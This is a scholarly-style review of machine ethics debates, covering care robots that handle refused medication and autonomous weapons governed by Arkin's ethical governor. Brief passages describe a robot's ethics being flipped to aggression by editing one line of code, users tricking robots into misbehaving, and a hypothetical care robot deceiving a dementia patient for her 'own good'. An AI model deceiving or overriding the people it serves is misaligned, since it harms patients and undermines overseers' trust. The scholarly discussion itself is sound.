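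Malle and Scheutz can answer the objection about codification by saying that moral competence comes in degrees. McDowell claims that every code will sometimes give the wrong answer, but a code could still give the right one most of the time. A care robot that handled the ordinary cases and asked a nurse about the rest would be partly competent. But it would have to notice when its norms did not fit the case, which takes judgement. Sparrow warns that if machines cannot identify ethical dilemmas, they cannot be relied on to call for help when one arises.

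The objection about right reasons does less damage to the programme. If a robot with explicit norms gives a painkiller without permission, it can report truthfully that the duty to relieve pain overrode the rule requiring permission. Purves might deny that the duty was the robot's reason, but the supervisor can still use the report to find and change what caused the act. A robot that runs on a language model may not be able to give even this kind of truthful report.

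Sparrow's argument about authority is more serious for moral communication, which Malle ranks highly. Malle wants robots that would openly report soldiers for violating human rights. A robot could state that a prisoner is unarmed and that the law forbids hitting him, and these statements are equally useful whoever makes them. But a comrade who says the same thing risks his friendships and perhaps his safety, and the others can hold him to it for the rest of his life, whereas a robot has no friendships to lose. The robot's warning may still prevent the blow, and experiments can measure how often people listen to such warnings, but Sparrow asks whether the robot has any standing to rebuke them.

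The practice of people blaming robots is easier to preserve. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* points out that military robots will sometimes err and argues that useful ones should be able to interpret people's expressions of blame and respond appropriately. If blame is a form of teaching, as Malle thinks, a robot can do this without feeling remorse.

Apology is the hardest case for the programme. If Rob drops a patient's medicine, it can explain what happened, order a replacement and change its grip. But if Sparrow is right that remorse makes no sense in a machine, saying "I'm sorry" would add only the appearance of remorse, which conflicts with Malle's aim that robots earn trust without deceiving anyone. To avoid deceiving the patient, Rob would explain what happened and leave the apology to the people who decided to put it at the bedside.

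## The objection that service robots do not need moral reasoning

Even if a robot could reason about right and wrong, a hospital or household would need a reason to want one that does. In *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*, van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018) demand that machine ethicists justify building such robots. They define an artificial moral agent (AMA) as an agent whose reasoning goes beyond safety and security. They leave aside whether anyone can build an AMA, examine seven reasons for doing so, and reject them all.

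Their critique drew several replies. *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019) collects answers from eight machine ethicists and commentators, who disagree with one another nearly as often as with the critique. In *Making Moral Machines*, Formosa and Ryan defend AMAs for some uses and urge caution about others. In *A neo‑aristotelian perspective on the need for artificial moral agents (AMAs)*, Sison and Redín (2021) side with the critics but think both camps lack a theory of what a moral agent is.

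The disagreement is mostly about Moor's explicit ethical agents, which reason from ethical principles. He contrasts them with implicit ethical agents, which are designed to behave well without being given such principles. A cash machine, for example, pays out the right sum without having a rule about honesty. Hardly anyone objects to building implicit agents, and Formosa and Ryan interpret the critics as asking robot makers to build only these.

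### Working in a hospital and having a moral role there

Allen and Wallach called artificial moral agents "necessary and, in a weak sense, inevitable", because robots are moving into places where their actions can hurt people. Scheutz's argument that any ordinary decision can turn into a dilemma supports the same conclusion. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins answer that this reasoning would apply to too many machines. Industrial robots have seriously injured and sometimes killed people, so they would need moral reasoning too. If harm includes leaks of personal data, so would an internet-connected television, fridge or kettle.

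Their central distinction is between being in a morally charged situation and having a moral role in it. A therapy dog in a home for elderly people is in such a situation because it could injure a frail resident. Its trainers make sure it is safe and reliable, but nobody expects it to reason about ethics. Corti, a program that listens to emergency calls, checks the caller's breathing and speech for signs of a heart attack and shows the result to the operator. Lives depend on these calls, but the operator makes the decision and is responsible for it.

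The claim of inevitability can mean two things. It may mean that robots will have moral roles, which is not inevitable, because people can keep those roles for themselves, as they do with Corti. Or it may mean only that robots will work where moral questions arise. That is true but unremarkable, because simple machines such as microwaves and coffee machines already operate in hospitals, where such questions arise.

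Fabio Fossa gives the most useful answer in Poulsen and colleagues. He points out that Corti leaves most of the task to a person. If a task requires moral judgement when a person does it, anyone who hands the whole task to a machine also hands over the moral role, even if unintentionally. For example, a fully automatic emergency service would have to decide who gets an ambulance.

Fossa shows what follows from automating a task completely, but not that anyone has to do so. Sison and Redín insist that no one does, since legislators could require a human in the loop, and the existence of landmines does not oblige any government to lay them. Poulsen and Winfield, both machine ethicists, also reject the argument from inevitability. Poulsen prefers to argue from the worldwide shortage of carers, which is close to what Malle assumes in his case for robots in care. The need for moral reasoning therefore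 depends on which tasks people decide to hand over entirely.

### Preventing harm

Scheutz has written that morally competent robots are "the only way to minimize human harm". Van Wynsberghe and Robbins reply that people have always had simpler ways to make dangerous machines safer. They put guards on lawn mowers and sensors in lift doors, and they keep chainsaws out of nurseries. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins add that ethics covers much more than safety, so a robot that only avoids hurting people should be called a safe robot. Calling it "moral" encourages patients to believe that it cares about them, which may help to sell it but deceives them.

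Formosa and Ryan agree that a toaster needs only to be safe. They think safety is not enough in three kinds of case, provided that handing the decision to a person would be impossible, too slow or otherwise unsuitable:

- Doing nothing would let someone come to harm, as when a person falls into a river.
- The robot has to weigh one person's safety against another's, as a robotic triage nurse would.
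- Safety conflicts with another value, as when a patient refuses medicine.

The river is the weakest of these examples. A smoke alarm also prevents harm that would follow from doing nothing, and it does no moral reasoning. Sison and Redín suggest keeping people away from the water or designing a separate rescue robot. Triage is harder, but a hospital can write down an order of priority for the robot to follow, so a committee does the moral reasoning beforehand. The refusal of medicine is the hardest to settle in advance, because what the robot ought to do depends on who is refusing what, and why.

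### A patient who refuses a dose

A robot might remind a woman living at home to take her tablets. It would speak to her at eight o'clock and again half an hour later, and alert a nurse if the tablets were still in the tray at ten. A locked compartment would prevent her from taking a second dose by mistake.

This design deals with forgetfulness and accidental overdoses without moral reasoning. It even deals with a simple refusal, because the nurse will find out and can talk to her. Formosa and Ryan worry that a robot built only for safety might try to make sure she always takes her medicine, ignoring her right to decide. But a designer who respects that right can build a robot that never forces or tricks her.

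Suppose she says at eight o'clock that the tablet makes her dizzy, that she will not take it, and that the robot must not tell the nurse. If the tablet is a vitamin, the robot can reasonably keep her secret. If it prevents epileptic seizures, a missed dose may be dangerous by the evening. And if an infection has left her confused, her refusal may not reflect what she wants. A fixed rule of always or never telling the nurse would therefore either break a confidence over a vitamin or risk a seizure.

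The designers can still improve the robot without giving it any ethics. They can ask her doctor to mark the drugs that the nurse must hear about, and they can explain this to her before she accepts the robot. The rule then contains the doctor's moral judgement.

Rules of this kind work as long as someone has foreseen which facts matter. Ten relevant yes-or-no facts, such as whether she is confused and whether she has already missed a dose, would produce 1,024 combinations. One rule can cover hundreds of them but may go badly wrong in a few. If a nurse is on call, the robot can report any refusal that its rules do not cover. But when nobody answers, as in the case of Rob and the painkiller, the robot will affect what happens whatever it does, even if it says nothing until morning.

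A robot that can weigh the considerations has an advantage here. Michael and Susan Leigh Anderson designed a system called EthEl that weighs the possible harm of a missed dose against respect for the patient's autonomy, guided by experts' judgements. Neither side offers figures to show whether such nights are common enough to justify the added complexity, and a second nurse on call might be a cheaper remedy.

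Poulsen and colleagues include two other similar care examples. In one, Fossa imagines a patient of sound mind who decides to stop eating, but her robot goes on feeding her gently. Nothing unsafe happens, yet many people would think the robot was doing something wrong. The example shows that safe behaviour can be wrong, though designers who thought of this case could let her switch the feeding off.

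Poulsen describes a self-driving wheelchair that lets an impatient user take over the controls and takes them back when the user is about to hit something. He considers handing over the controls an ethical decision because it gives the user more independence, and he wants safety to have priority when the two conflict. An engineer could achieve the same result with a switch and a proximity sensor. Poulsen's stronger argument is that good care varies from one person to the next, so a robot should adapt to what each patient values. In a study with 102 participants, he and a colleague found that people considered a care robot designed to do this acceptable and usable.

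### Robots that nobody can predict

Another argument for AMAs is that as robots become more complicated, their makers can no longer foresee everything they will do, so the robots will need moral competence to govern their own behaviour. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins would instead restrict where such robots work. The designers of AlphaGo, Google's program for the board game Go, could not predict its next move, but no move on a Go board can hurt anyone. Robbins later called a related idea "envelopment". A dishwasher, for example, washes dishes inside a closed box, so it cannot hit a passer-by as a humanoid robot at the sink might.

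Formosa and Ryan reply that some machines are useful only outside a controlled environment. Confining self-driving cars to special zones would leave people exposed to more dangerous human drivers everywhere else. Even inside a zone, a car might break down in front of another or an animal might get through the fence. A home is less controlled than a Go board but more controlled than a road. The reminder robot's locked compartment is a small controlled environment, and it prevents the most dangerous mistake without any reasoning. A robot that cooks, lifts, fetches and answers the door would be much harder to confine.

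Alejandro Rosas argues in Poulsen and colleagues that the concern should be how many kinds of situation a robot can understand and act in, rather than how unpredictable it is, and he cites AlphaGo in support. He thinks designers can write all the rules for a care robot with a narrow job, much as they do for a cash machine. But a robot that could learn about any subject and move about freely would learn how people come to harm, and he thinks it would be unwise to teach it this without also teaching it that harm is bad. His is the strongest version of the argument from complexity, and he concedes that narrow robots can do without moral reasoning.

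### Public trust

Supporters of AMAs also hope that people will have more confidence in machines with moral competence. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins respond that it depends on whom or what the public is supposed to trust. Trusting the algorithm requires opening it to inspection, trusting the designers requires a code of conduct, and trusting the development process requires standards and certificates. None of these requires the robot to reason about ethics. They also doubt that people can trust a machine in the full sense, since a machine that breaks can only disappoint its owner, not betray her as a friend does by breaking a promise. Finally, they find it inconsistent to promote AMAs because robots are unpredictable while also expecting people to trust them.

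Formosa and Ryan accept that moral competence could lower trust as well as raise it. A robot that weighs several values may be harder to predict than one that follows a fixed rule. A care robot might even deceive a patient with dementia into taking her medicine because it calculates that this is for her own good. They conclude that trust does not favour either side in general.

Winfield is also sceptical that moral competence increases trust, since only field trials could show whether it does. He would prefer robots that explain themselves. In an example he gives in Poulsen et al., an elderly woman asks her care robot why it has just done something, or what it would do if she forgot her medicine. If the robot then behaves as it said it would, she may come to trust it. An ordinary reminder robot could give her those answers, so wanting people to trust robots is a better reason to build robots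 that explain themselves than robots that reason morally.

### The fourth glass of wine

In the film *Robot & Frank*, a retired burglar persuades his care robot to help him steal again. A robot that could judge requests might have refused. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins object that such a robot would restrict people's freedom, and that it is often unclear which uses are wrong. They imagine a woman who has been drinking at home with her partner and tries to escape in her car when he becomes violent. The car detects alcohol on her breath and will not start. In their other example, an elderly person asks a robot for a fourth glass of wine.

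The defenders disagree about whether the robot should bring the wine. Formosa and Ryan would usually have it do so, because people do not normally override one another's choices for the sake of perfect health. Poulsen ranks well-being above pleasure. The Andersons would have the robot contact the patient's doctor and refuse the wine if the doctor had asked for a warning about heavy drinking. Erica Neely, a philosopher who also contributed to the paper by Poulsen and colleagues, says the answer depends on what the robot is for. If it merely extends its owner's reach, as a mechanical grabber does, it should fetch the glass. But it should probably refuse if the owner has accepted it as a guardian of his health, unless he is dying and only needs to be comfortable.

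This disagreement supports the critics' claim that the right answer is unclear, but it does not show that a simpler robot would avoid the problem. A robot that fetches whatever its owner asks for will bring the wine every time, and one with a limit of three glasses will never bring the fourth, so in both cases somebody has already decided whether the owner gets a fourth glass. Formosa and Ryan make the same point about the car, whose lock cannot take account of the violence. The simpler machine's main advantage is that its owner knows beforehand what it will do.

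### Whether machines would judge better

Some machine ethicists expect robots to surpass people morally. The computer scientist James Gips wrote in 1994 that few people live as moral saints but that a robot could. It would never get tired or favour its relatives. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins reply that calling robots morally better requires a standard, and that philosophers dispute whether moral truths exist and how anyone could know them. A robot's consistency does not help if its judgements are wrong. They add that moral judgement may need emotions, which machines lack.

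Formosa and Ryan avoid the dispute about moral truth by comparing a person and a machine in the same emergency. A driver with a fraction of a second to choose between hitting a tree and hitting a child acts on instinct, whereas a car might have time to weigh moral considerations. They think it is better to weigh these before making a life-or-death decision. But a car that deliberates with the wrong priorities could do worse than a frightened driver. Their reply also covers only decisions that people have no time to think through, and very few decisions in a care home are that urgent.

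Rosas points out that people already agree on a good deal, including human rights, and could give a machine the principles they share. Winfield, who has built such robots, is the least hopeful. He says in Poulsen and colleagues that his experiments showed it is a fallacy that robots can resolve ethical dilemmas better than people.

The last of the seven reasons is that building AMAs will teach people about morality. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins answer that programmers work from ethical theories, while people's actual judgements depend on emotion, evolution and irrelevant details of the situation. This is a fair objection to a project that begins with Kant or utilitarianism, but it is weaker against the Navy programme, which began by studying how people judge.

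The Andersons also claim a concrete result from their program MedEthEx. According to Formosa and Ryan, it used machine learning to extract from experts' judgements a principle of medical ethics that nobody had stated before. Sison and Redín suspect that people could learn such things in other ways. In any case, this reason supports building AMAs in a laboratory, but not selling them.

### How easily an ethical robot becomes an unethical one

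Winfield also gives a reason against AMAs. He reports in Poulsen and colleagues that in 2018 he and Dieter Vanderelst turned an ethical robot into a competitive or an aggressive one by changing less than one line of code. So small a change was enough because a few lines contained all the robot's ethical rules. A robot that can work out which actions would help a person can also work out which would harm her, and whoever controls the program decides which kind it selects.

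Kasenberg and Scheutz's simulated vacuum cleaner has the same weakness. If someone set the weight of a person's injury to zero, the machine would leave broken glass on the floor forever rather than damage itself cleaning it up.

Criminals can tamper with any robot, and removing the force limit from a robot that lifts patients would also be dangerous. But Winfield thinks AMAs are unusually vulnerable because compromising their ethical rules could cause so much harm. Besides criminals, he mentions accidental changes and users who trick a robot into misbehaving.

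His answer is to test and certify these robots more strictly than others, and to oversee them more closely once they are in use. Engineers could also place a simple mechanical limit outside the moral program, so that no change to the robot's values would let it grip a patient too hard. But a mechanical limit cannot stop a robot from lying to her, and such limits protect her less as more of the robot's good behaviour depends on its judgement.

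### Moral deskilling

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins also raise a worry from the philosopher Shannon Vallor, who wrote about "moral deskilling" in 2015. People become good at moral judgement partly by practising it, so they may lose the ability if machines judge for them. On a view that goes back to Aristotle, this would be a loss even if the machines judged perfectly, because exercising moral judgement is part of living well.

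Poulsen compares this worry to Socrates' complaint that writing would make people forgetful, which Poulsen says nobody has shown to be true. Neely expects people to go on making many moral decisions themselves, just as she still does some arithmetic without a calculator. Formosa and Ryan take the worry more seriously. They think it would be perverse to refuse better decisions just so that people could keep making worse ones. But they want caution in care work, where carers exercise important moral skills, and they suggest that people could also practise these skills through literature and video games. Sison and Redín doubt that such practice is equivalent to dealing with another person.

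All of this is conjecture, since neither side cites measurements of moral skill in people who have worked beside such machines. The risk probably differs greatly from task to task. Having a machine count tablets does not erode anyone's moral skill, but a trainee nurse whose robot handles every refusal may never learn how to sit with a frightened patient and find out what is wrong. Designers can avoid this by having the robot pass refusals to the nurse, as the simple reminder already does. Vallor's worry therefore supports keeping people involved even in decisions that a robot could make well.

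### An Aristotelian argument for the same conclusion

Sison and Redín agree with van Wynsberghe and Robbins's conclusion but find their reasons too shallow. Most of the seven reasons concern practical benefits, and benefits that look doubtful now may become real later. Sison and Redín look for a more permanent reason in Aristotle's account of voluntary action, in which a voluntary act originates in an agent who wants some end and knows what she is doing. A machine, however complex or adaptable, has no desires of its own and chooses only the means to a goal that people have set for it. It therefore performs no voluntary acts and cannot be a moral agent.

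Sison and Redín add that being a good person, unlike being good at chess, depends on the whole of one's life. A robot that responds well when someone refuses medicine would therefore be good only at that job. They would judge it as Aristotle judges a product or a tool, by how well it does its work, and reserve moral praise and blame for the people behind it.

Sison and Redín's argument has the same weakness as other arguments from moral agency. A hospital can agree that its robot is a tool and still need to know whether the tool should keep the woman's secret about her tablets. On that practical question, Sison and Redín come close to their opponents. They reject Formosa and Ryan's defence of AMAs but praise the pair for judging each use in its context, which resembles what Aristotle called practical wisdom.

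### The proposed moratorium

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins end by calling for a moratorium on the sale of robots claimed to have ethical reasoning skills, so that academics can keep studying the issues without exposing the public to the technology. Winfield replied in 2019 that the call was premature because commercial development of explicit ethical agents had not begun. He knew of only a handful of laboratory prototypes.

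A ban also needs more support than the critique provides. Weak reasons for a product are not enough to make selling it illegal, and many products that nobody needs are sold legally. If the danger is that buyers will believe the robot cares about them, a rule against misleading advertising would deal with it more directly. A ban would take a choice away from buyers who understand what they are getting, for their own protection, and such a paternalistic policy needs a stronger defence than one that protects other people. The hard cases do not support a ban either. The car that refuses to start for the fleeing woman contains only a simple lock, and few people conclude from her story that all such locks should be illegal.

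The proposal is more persuasive if it applies only to the claim that a robot is moral. Amanda Sharkey complains that researchers call robots "ethical" too readily, and companies have more to gain from using the word than researchers do. Regulators could require evidence before anyone advertises a robot as moral, while still allowing the sale of a reminder robot that weighs a patient's refusal.

### Household robots and language models

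Fossa described AMAs in 2019 as morally sensitive tools, and Freire and colleagues' 2026 term "agentic tool" expresses a similar idea. The machines have changed more than the arguments. In 2018, someone had to add moral reasoning to a robot separately. A household robot that runs on a large language model has learned many norms from its training text, and it will respond in some way to a request for a fourth glass of wine even if its makers never thought about wine. It is also closer to the robot Rosas had in mind, because its owner can ask it about almost anything.

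Whether such a robot is an AMA depends on the definition. Formosa and Ryan allow that a neural network trained on ethical data could count as an explicit ethical agent, but someone who requires principles that people can inspect would disagree. Either way, the robot's makers can no longer leave moral reasoning out, though they can still follow much of the critics' advice by limiting what the robot may do on its own judgement.

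For example, when the woman with the tablets says that they make her dizzy, an older reminder system records only a missed dose. A robot with a language model can tell the nurse about the dizziness, which may be a side effect the doctor should know about, and leave the decision to the nurse and the patient. Its makers must still work out what it will do if she asks it not to tell anyone.

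## Would military robots obey the law of war better than soldiers?

Unlike a care robot, which can usually call a nurse if it is unsure what to do about a refused dose, an armed robot that has lost radio contact has nobody to ask. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, still expects armed robots to obey the law of war better than soldiers do, though not perfectly. The most important duties here are distinction and proportionality. Distinction requires fighters to attack only military targets and to spare civilians, as well as enemies who have surrendered or are too badly wounded to fight. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage.

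### Why Arkin expects fewer crimes

Arkin, in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010), begins with how people behave in combat. His main evidence is an anonymous survey of 1,320 soldiers and 447 Marines that the US Army Surgeon General's office carried out in Iraq in 2006. About 10 per cent reported mistreating noncombatants, and 17 per cent agreed that all noncombatants should be treated as insurgents. Well over a third would allow torture to save a comrade's life or to get important information about insurgents.

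| Answer | Soldiers | Marines |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed that noncombatants should be treated with dignity and respect | 47% | 38% |
| Did not agree that they would report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent noncombatant | 45% | 60% |
| Would report a comrade for needlessly damaging private property | 43% | 30% |
| Had faced ethical situations in which they did not know how to respond | 28% | 31% |

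Troops with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to mistreat noncombatants as those with low levels, and violations were also more common among troops who had lost a team member. Arkin adds other causes from studies of war crimes, including revenge, frustration, inexperience and unclear orders.

The survey supports his claim that anger leads to abuse, but it does not give a crime rate that a robot would have to beat. Wood (2007), in *Defense Department Releases Mental Health Assessment Findings*, reports that mistreatment meant stealing from noncombatants, hitting or kicking them, or needlessly damaging property, none of which is an unlawful killing. Gale Pollock, the Army's acting surgeon general, told reporters that the troops had not acted on their bad thoughts. That may be true of torture, but it does not fit the 10 per cent who admitted mistreating people.

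Arkin argues that a robot would avoid many of these failings. It feels no fear or anger. It need not protect itself, so when it is unsure about a target it can wait, even if waiting gets it destroyed. It could have better sensors than a person and combine information from more sources before firing. It need not share the human habit of fitting new information to existing expectations, which Arkin thinks contributed to the USS *Vincennes* shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988. It could also report violations by the soldiers around it.

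Some of these advantages depend on what an army chooses to build. Arkin thinks an ethical robot must put civilians' lives before its own survival, but he admits that nothing guarantees robots will be built this way, and the owner of an expensive robot may want it to defend itself. Emotions also explain only some killings of civilians. Arkin's list of motives includes genocide, collective punishment and strategic usefulness, which are often the policies of leaders. A robot without hatred would not start a massacre in a rage, but it would carry one out if its rules allowed it, whereas some soldiers refuse to.

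### How the ethical governor works

Arkin and his colleagues put part of this idea into a program called the ethical governor, named after the device James Watt used to keep steam engines running safely. The program checks every lethal action the robot's software proposes before the hardware can carry it out.

1. The robot's controller proposes an attack.
2. The governor turns sensor readings, maps and orders into statements such as "the target is inside the kill zone", the area where commanders have authorised attacks. It also needs to know what kind of target this is and how certain the robot's perception is. If the certainty is too low, the robot may not fire, but it may manoeuvre for a better look.
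3. The governor checks the prohibitions. Those from the law of war stay in long-term memory, and changing them requires two keys. Those for the current mission are in short-term memory. A single prohibition that applies is enough to suppress the attack.
4. It looks for an obligation to attack, such as an order to engage enemy convoys. If there is none, it suppresses the attack.
5. It estimates the harm that each available weapon would do from each possible release point. It discards the options that would break a prohibition and searches the rest for one that destroys the target with the least harm to civilians and buildings. This harm must also stay below a limit that depends on the target's importance.
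6. If an option passes, the robot may attack. If none does, the robot goes on with its mission, and the governor reports the reason to the planning software and the operator.

In symbols, the governor permits an attack *a* only if

λ ≥ τ, no prohibition holds, at least one obligation holds, and H(a) ≤ L(m)

Here λ is the robot's certainty about the target and τ is the threshold that people set before the mission. H(a) is the expected civilian harm, m is the military importance of the target on a scale from 1 to 5, and L(m) is the most harm the governor allows at that level. In the prototype, L allowed no civilian harm at level 1, low at level 2, medium at levels 3 and 4, and high at level 5. The team made these values up for the demonstration.

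Kasenberg and Scheutz's vacuum cleaner could break any norm if the drawbacks of following it were large enough. The governor's prohibitions, by contrast, are absolute, so even the most important target cannot justify bombing a hospital. Where no prohibition applies, the governor weighs civilian lives against military gain, and the person who sets m decides how many civilian deaths a given gain can justify.

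### Two simulated attacks

The team tested the prototype in MissionLab, a robot mission simulator, on an imaginary drone carrying missiles and 500-pound bombs. For the test, the drone's controller proposed attacking every enemy it identified.

In one scenario, enemy soldiers are attending a funeral in a cemetery inside the kill zone. The governor suppresses the attack because they are close to a cultural landmark, which a prohibition protects. In the other, an enemy convoy has stopped between a hospital, a crowded apartment building and a taxi. No prohibition applies to the convoy itself, and the drone is obliged to attack convoys. The governor rejects a release point from which a bomb would damage the hospital, and searches until it finds one that spares both buildings. The people in the taxi may still die, which the limit allows.

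These runs showed that the program applies its rules in the intended order and can choose a less harmful attack, but not that it would spare the right people in a war. The program protected the soldiers at the funeral because of the graves. If the burial had been in an unmarked field, this prohibition would not have applied, and only the estimate of civilian harm could have protected the mourners' families.

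Arkin called his first steps very preliminary and said it was too early to tell whether the project would succeed. Communications of the ACM reported that it was unclear when, if ever, the Defense Department intended to use the system.

### Telling civilians from fighters

The simulation treated the soldiers and the convoy as already identified. Arkin acknowledged that this was a major assumption, but believed robots would eventually be able to identify targets accurately in the confusion of battle. Human Rights Watch rejected the whole idea, claiming that fully autonomous weapons would be "unable to meet legal standards" (quoted in Schmitt and Thurnher, *Out of the Loop*, 2013).

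Sparrow, in *Robots and Respect* (2016), describes the debate between Arkin and his critics as two rounds, and mostly sides with the critics in the first. A robot would have to distinguish a rifle from a metal tube or a folded umbrella while it and its target were moving. Recognising a weapon would not be enough, because in many parts of the world men carry weapons as a matter of honour, peacekeepers may be present, and children climb on old tanks in playgrounds. A wounded soldier lying apart from his comrades is not a lawful target, but he may look just like one lying in ambush. People often tell such cases apart because they know how others tend to behave in the circumstances.

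In the second round, Sparrow thinks Arkin has a better reply, which is to limit where the robots fight and what they attack. Few civilians travel in submarines, and tanks have distinctive shapes and heat signatures. Sparrow rejects the claim that autonomous weapons can never distinguish military from civilian vehicles and aircraft, because existing systems could already do so reliably in some settings.

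Robots may have difficulty recognizing surrender even in those settings. Sparrow considers beacons that would signal surrender to the robots, which might work better for ships and tanks than for individual soldiers. But a ship holed below the waterline, with its whole crew struggling to keep it afloat, may look the same on radar as one that can still fight.

### Weighing harm against military advantage

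The governor compares the expected civilian harm with m but does not calculate m. Whether destroying a convoy is worth risking the people in a taxi depends on what the convoy is carrying, what the enemy will do without it, and whether a later attack could achieve the same result at less risk. If the bridge ahead of the convoy has just collapsed, stopping the convoy may be pointless, but a governor still using the morning's value of m would accept the same civilian deaths for almost no military gain.

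Sparrow doubts that a computer could make these judgements without human-level general intelligence. He wrote this before current language models, which can discuss a convoy's military value in some detail. Their discussion can be plausible without their judgements being reliable, though, and a weapon may lack information that headquarters has.

Arkin suggested letting an operator watch the robot's ethical reasoning and intervene. Sparrow replies that this gives up much of the military advantage of autonomy, since the robot would need a radio link and could act only as fast as its operator. Others propose that the robot call for help only when it is unsure, but Sparrow doubts that a machine would recognise the difficult cases.

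Commanders can avoid some of this by doing the weighing beforehand. *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons*, an article in a journal of military ethics, gives the example of a robot that clears an enemy trench within a short period and with no civilians present. The article argues that a commander who may lawfully shell the trench needs no further judgement during the attack, whether the weapon is artillery or a robot. This is convincing for proportionality but less so for surrender, because a gun crew miles away cannot see soldiers raising their hands, whereas a robot in the trench could. A robot meant to do better than a soldier should stop firing when a soldier would have to.

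### Heller's defence and the answer to it

The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller gives the most thorough recent defence in *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023). He argues that nearly every objection to these weapons rests on the idea that they are unacceptable because they are not human. On compliance with the law of war, he concludes that "humans are the problem, not the solution". He adds a long list of mental biases to Arkin's account of soldiers' emotions. People notice what confirms their beliefs, judge by stereotypes and are too sure of themselves, and training does little to help in complex situations.

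In a May 2025 reply to Heller, Schwarz and Renic accept that soldiers are flawed but object that he compares real soldiers with imaginary machines. Heller says that identifying combatants and recognising surrender involve "little more than object recognition", and he supports his confidence in the technology with figures from two companies. One claimed 94.78 per cent accuracy at recognising objects. The other claimed nearly 95 per cent certainty at detecting weapons, in a promotional video for a product for places like shopping malls and hotels.

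Even a detector that really was 95 per cent accurate could be disastrous in a crowd. Suppose, for illustration, that 10 people in a crowd of 1,000 are armed, and that the detector classifies 95 per cent of the armed people and 95 per cent of the unarmed people correctly. It would flag 9 or 10 armed people and about 50 unarmed ones, so more than four in five of the people it flagged would have no weapon. Newer vision systems may be far more accurate, but even a perfect weapon detector would flag a man who carries a rifle as a matter of honour.

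Schwarz and Renic also point out that a weapon may learn from poor or synthetic data, and that in real battle enemies hide, camouflage themselves and try to deceive sensors. A system that performs well in tests may fail when its surroundings differ slightly from its training data. They call the belief that autonomous weapons will behave better than people an article of faith. Their evidence shows that Heller compares machines with soldiers without measurements of how the machines perform, but not that machines will never do better. They accept that more data and better hardware will probably reduce some of the problems.

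The symposium on Heller's article ended with his response to his critics, *The Fetishization of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2025). In November 2025, Shany's *Programmed to Obey* still described the question of whether autonomous weapons can outperform people as an ongoing debate, and took no side. Supporting Arkin's claim would require counting the unlawful attacks by robots and by soldiers doing the same job under similar conditions, and nobody in this exchange does that.

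### Better than whom?

Arkin thinks that if someone did make that count and the robots did better, using them would be justified because fewer civilians would die. Sparrow objects that the standard should be perfection when innocent lives are at stake. A soldier who deliberately or negligently kills two civilians for every ten enemy fighters cannot excuse himself by saying that others kill three. Soldiers can obey the law, so we may demand that they always do.

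Sparrow's objection is right about deliberate and negligent killing. But soldiers also make honest mistakes, and a robot's errors may be more like those. If a commander has tested the robot, limited its task and found it safer than any alternative, the fact that it will sometimes err is not enough to show that using it is negligent. The objection is stronger against an army that uses the robot when it could have used something safer.

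A soldier with machine assistance may be safer still. *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* argues that a weapon's reliability always depends on who uses it and where, so the proper comparison is between people using autonomous weapons and people using conventional ones. Extending the comparison to people with the best available aids weakens much of Arkin's case. Better sensors can inform a human operator, and an operator far from the battlefield does not need to shoot first in self-defence. A governor could block a person's shot as easily as a robot's, and a robot could report soldiers' crimes without being armed.

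This leaves the armed robot with three advantages over the assisted soldier. It has no anger, it reacts faster, and it can operate without a radio link. The first is an ethical advantage, and the other two are mainly military. Fighting from a distance does not free people from anger. Arkin cites reports of misconduct by drone crews and warns that killing from afar can numb those who do it.

The human role can also become nominal. Schwarz and Renic describe systems of the kind developed under the US programme Project Maven, in which software proposes targets and a person approves as many as 80 an hour, or one every 45 seconds. An operator who accepts nearly everything adds little judgement, so military robots are best compared with soldiers who have both machine help and enough time to disagree with it.

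### Sparrow's argument about responsibility

Some critics think that autonomous weapons would be wrong even if they complied well with the law. Setting aside objections about human dignity, the best known is about responsibility. Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their arms and want to surrender. It made no targeting error. It may have calculated that guarding prisoners would cost too much. A human pilot would face a war crimes charge, and Sparrow asks who should be tried here. His argument runs as follows:

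1. It is wrong to fight with a weapon if typically nobody can justly be held responsible for the deaths it causes.
2. The designers are not responsible for choices that they could neither predict nor control.
3. The commanding officer is not responsible for targets that the machine chose for itself.
4. The machine is not responsible, because nobody can punish it.
5. It is therefore wrong to fight with such a weapon.

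Sparrow bases the first premise on respect for the enemy. He argues that killing people without anyone answering for the decision treats them like vermin, and that their relatives are entitled to know who was responsible for the deaths and why they happened. The premise also has a practical justification, since courts cannot deter war crimes if there is nobody to prosecute.

For the second premise, Sparrow compares designers to parents, who are not responsible for what their children do after leaving home. Designers who have warned the army that the weapon may attack the wrong targets have a further defence, because the army then accepts the risk. The third premise requires more than unpredictability, since an officer who orders an artillery barrage is responsible for shells that land in the wrong place. Sparrow accepts that officers are responsible for existing autonomous weapons in the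 same way. But if future weapons really choose their own targets, an officer's orders no longer determine whom they kill, and punishing the officer would be unfair.

The fourth premise depends on what counts as punishment. An army could switch the robot off, cut its pay if it had any, or destroy it. Sparrow thinks none of this is punishment unless the robot suffers in a way that could move people to sympathy and would make punishing an innocent robot a serious wrong. A robot capable of such suffering would be a person, so sending it to war in place of a soldier would only put a different person at risk.

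Sparrow compares these weapons to child soldiers, who make their own decisions but are too young to bear full responsibility for them. He expects robots to reach the same stage easily but to have great difficulty getting past it.

### Commanders, designers and tolerable failure

Simpson and Müller (2016), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, draw the opposite conclusion from the comparison with child soldiers. The Lord's Resistance Army abducted children in central Africa and made them fight. Few people doubt that Joseph Kony, the group's leader, and the adults who helped him arm the children are responsible for what those children did. Someone who gives a dangerous task to an agent not competent to perform it is responsible for the result, and Simpson and Müller say the same of those who deploy nearly autonomous robots.

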